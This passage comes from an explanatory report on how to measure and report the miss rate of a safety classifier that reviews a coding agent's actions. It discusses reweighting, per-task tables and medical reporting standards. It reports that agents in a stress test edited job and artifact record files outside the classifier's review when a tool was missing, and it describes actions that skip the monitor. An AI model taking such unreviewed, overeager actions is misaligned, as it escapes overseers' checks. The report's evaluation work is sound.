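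Factorizable joint shift is a more flexible model, in which each example's weight is the product of a factor that depends only on its features and a factor that depends only on its class. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, explains that such a shift amounts to a prevalence shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. The FNR can change under this model because the feature factor gives some dangerous actions more weight than others. However, Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, warns that unlabeled data can't identify the shift without further assumptions. With two classes, a different version of the model fits the same data for each possible prevalence.

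None of these models can make up for kinds of action that are missing from the labeled examples, because they all work by reweighting those examples. If the examples include deleted branches but no leaked passwords, reweighting can't show how often the classifier misses leaked passwords.

### Whether to correct at all

Some people would object that a stress test is meant to find where a system fails, not to predict production. Ji and colleagues found that when an agent could not locate the expected command-line tool, it often edited the files that record jobs or artifacts instead, and auto mode does not review such edits. An engineer needs to know this however rare artifact cleanup is. If artifact cleanup made up 1% of the dangerous actions in production, its 93% miss rate would add less than one percentage point to a reweighted FNR, and a reader of that figure would not notice the problem.

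Averages can also hide differences in whether the classifier helps at all. Ji and colleagues ran the same tasks with all permission checks switched off and compared how many the agent completed safely.

| Task family | Completed safely without checks | Completed safely with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Branch cleanup | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Job cancellation | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Service restart | 43.8% | 59.4% |
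| Artifact cleanup | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| All | 29.7% | 32.8% |

The overall gain of three points comes entirely from service restarts, where five more of the 32 tasks ended safely. One fewer artifact cleanup task ended safely, which may be chance. Someone who uses agents mainly to delete old branches would learn little from the average.

A production mix also goes out of date. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August, and in October Anthropic announced it would become the default in most other Claude apps. The new users may ask for different things, and Anthropic says auto mode lets tasks run longer without interruption. Weights from a spring audit might no longer match production by autumn, even if the classifier stayed the same.

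These are good reasons not to replace a stress-test result with a corrected one, but a team can publish both. Engineers can use the FNR for each stratum to find weaknesses, users can use it to forecast performance, and readers with an unusual workload can apply their own weights. The main risk is that people will quote the corrected figure without its conditions, as they did with "17% on production traffic". A corrected figure is therefore worth publishing only if someone has measured the production shares, and it should include the date of that measurement. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate one for auto mode yet.

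### What a report should state

A reader who wants to compare two miss rates needs at least the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Where the dangerous actions came from and what made them count as dangerous | Denied prompts, planted commands and synthetic attacks contain different kinds of action |
| Prevalence in the test set and, if known, in production | Precision and the number of misses depend on it |
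| FNR and FPR for each stratum, with counts | Readers can apply their own mix, and can see whether a low FNR comes from blocking almost everything |
| Coverage, meaning the share of dangerous actions that the classifier reviewed | A miss by design needs a different remedy from a misjudgment |
| Confidence intervals, and the effective sample size after any reweighting | A rate may rest on nine misses |
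| Versions of the classifier and the agent, with dates | Either can change within weeks |
| Expected misses per 100,000 actions | This turns a rate into an amount of potential harm |

Anthropic's August announcement is a good example of the first item. It warns against taking the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks as the rate on real traffic, and explains that the attacks are more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The only rate Anthropic has published for real overeager actions is higher, at 17% for an earlier version, but without the warning a reader could easily assume that real traffic must be safer than deliberate attacks. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate an interval for the 7%.

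A report should list coverage on its own line because it depends on users' settings as well as the product's design. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands, according to the same announcement, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Commands that match the narrower of these rules skip the classifier, so two teams with the same version of auto mode can have different miss rates.

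Medicine has had a reporting standard for such studies, STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it, and the current list has 30 items. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* names several that apply equally well to action classifiers: the intended use of the test, the reference standard, the cutoff for a positive result, whether the test's readers were masked, the treatment of missing data, and confidence intervals. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that STARD also recommends describing how severe the disease was among the participants, which is the medical version of reporting case mix.

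STARD also recommends a full table of test results against true status. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI systems that detect abnormal breathing sounds, explains that a single measure can depend on how many sick and healthy people are in the sample. Many of the studies it covers did not report enough figures to reconstruct a confusion matrix, and neither did Anthropic's spring evaluation. Ji and colleagues, however, published all four counts for every task family.

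A version for AI systems, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it puts more emphasis on data sources, labeling and external evaluation. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it and that AI may develop faster than the checklist. Studies only partly follow even the older standard. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. That is a reason to keep a checklist for action classifiers short.

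The expected number of misses per 100,000 actions is 100,000 × prevalence × FNR. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an FNR of 17% means 17 misses and an FNR of 81% means 81. But if prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, an FNR of 17% could mean anywhere from about 2 to 170 misses. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight, this hundredfold uncertainty matters more than the fivefold gap between the two miss rates.
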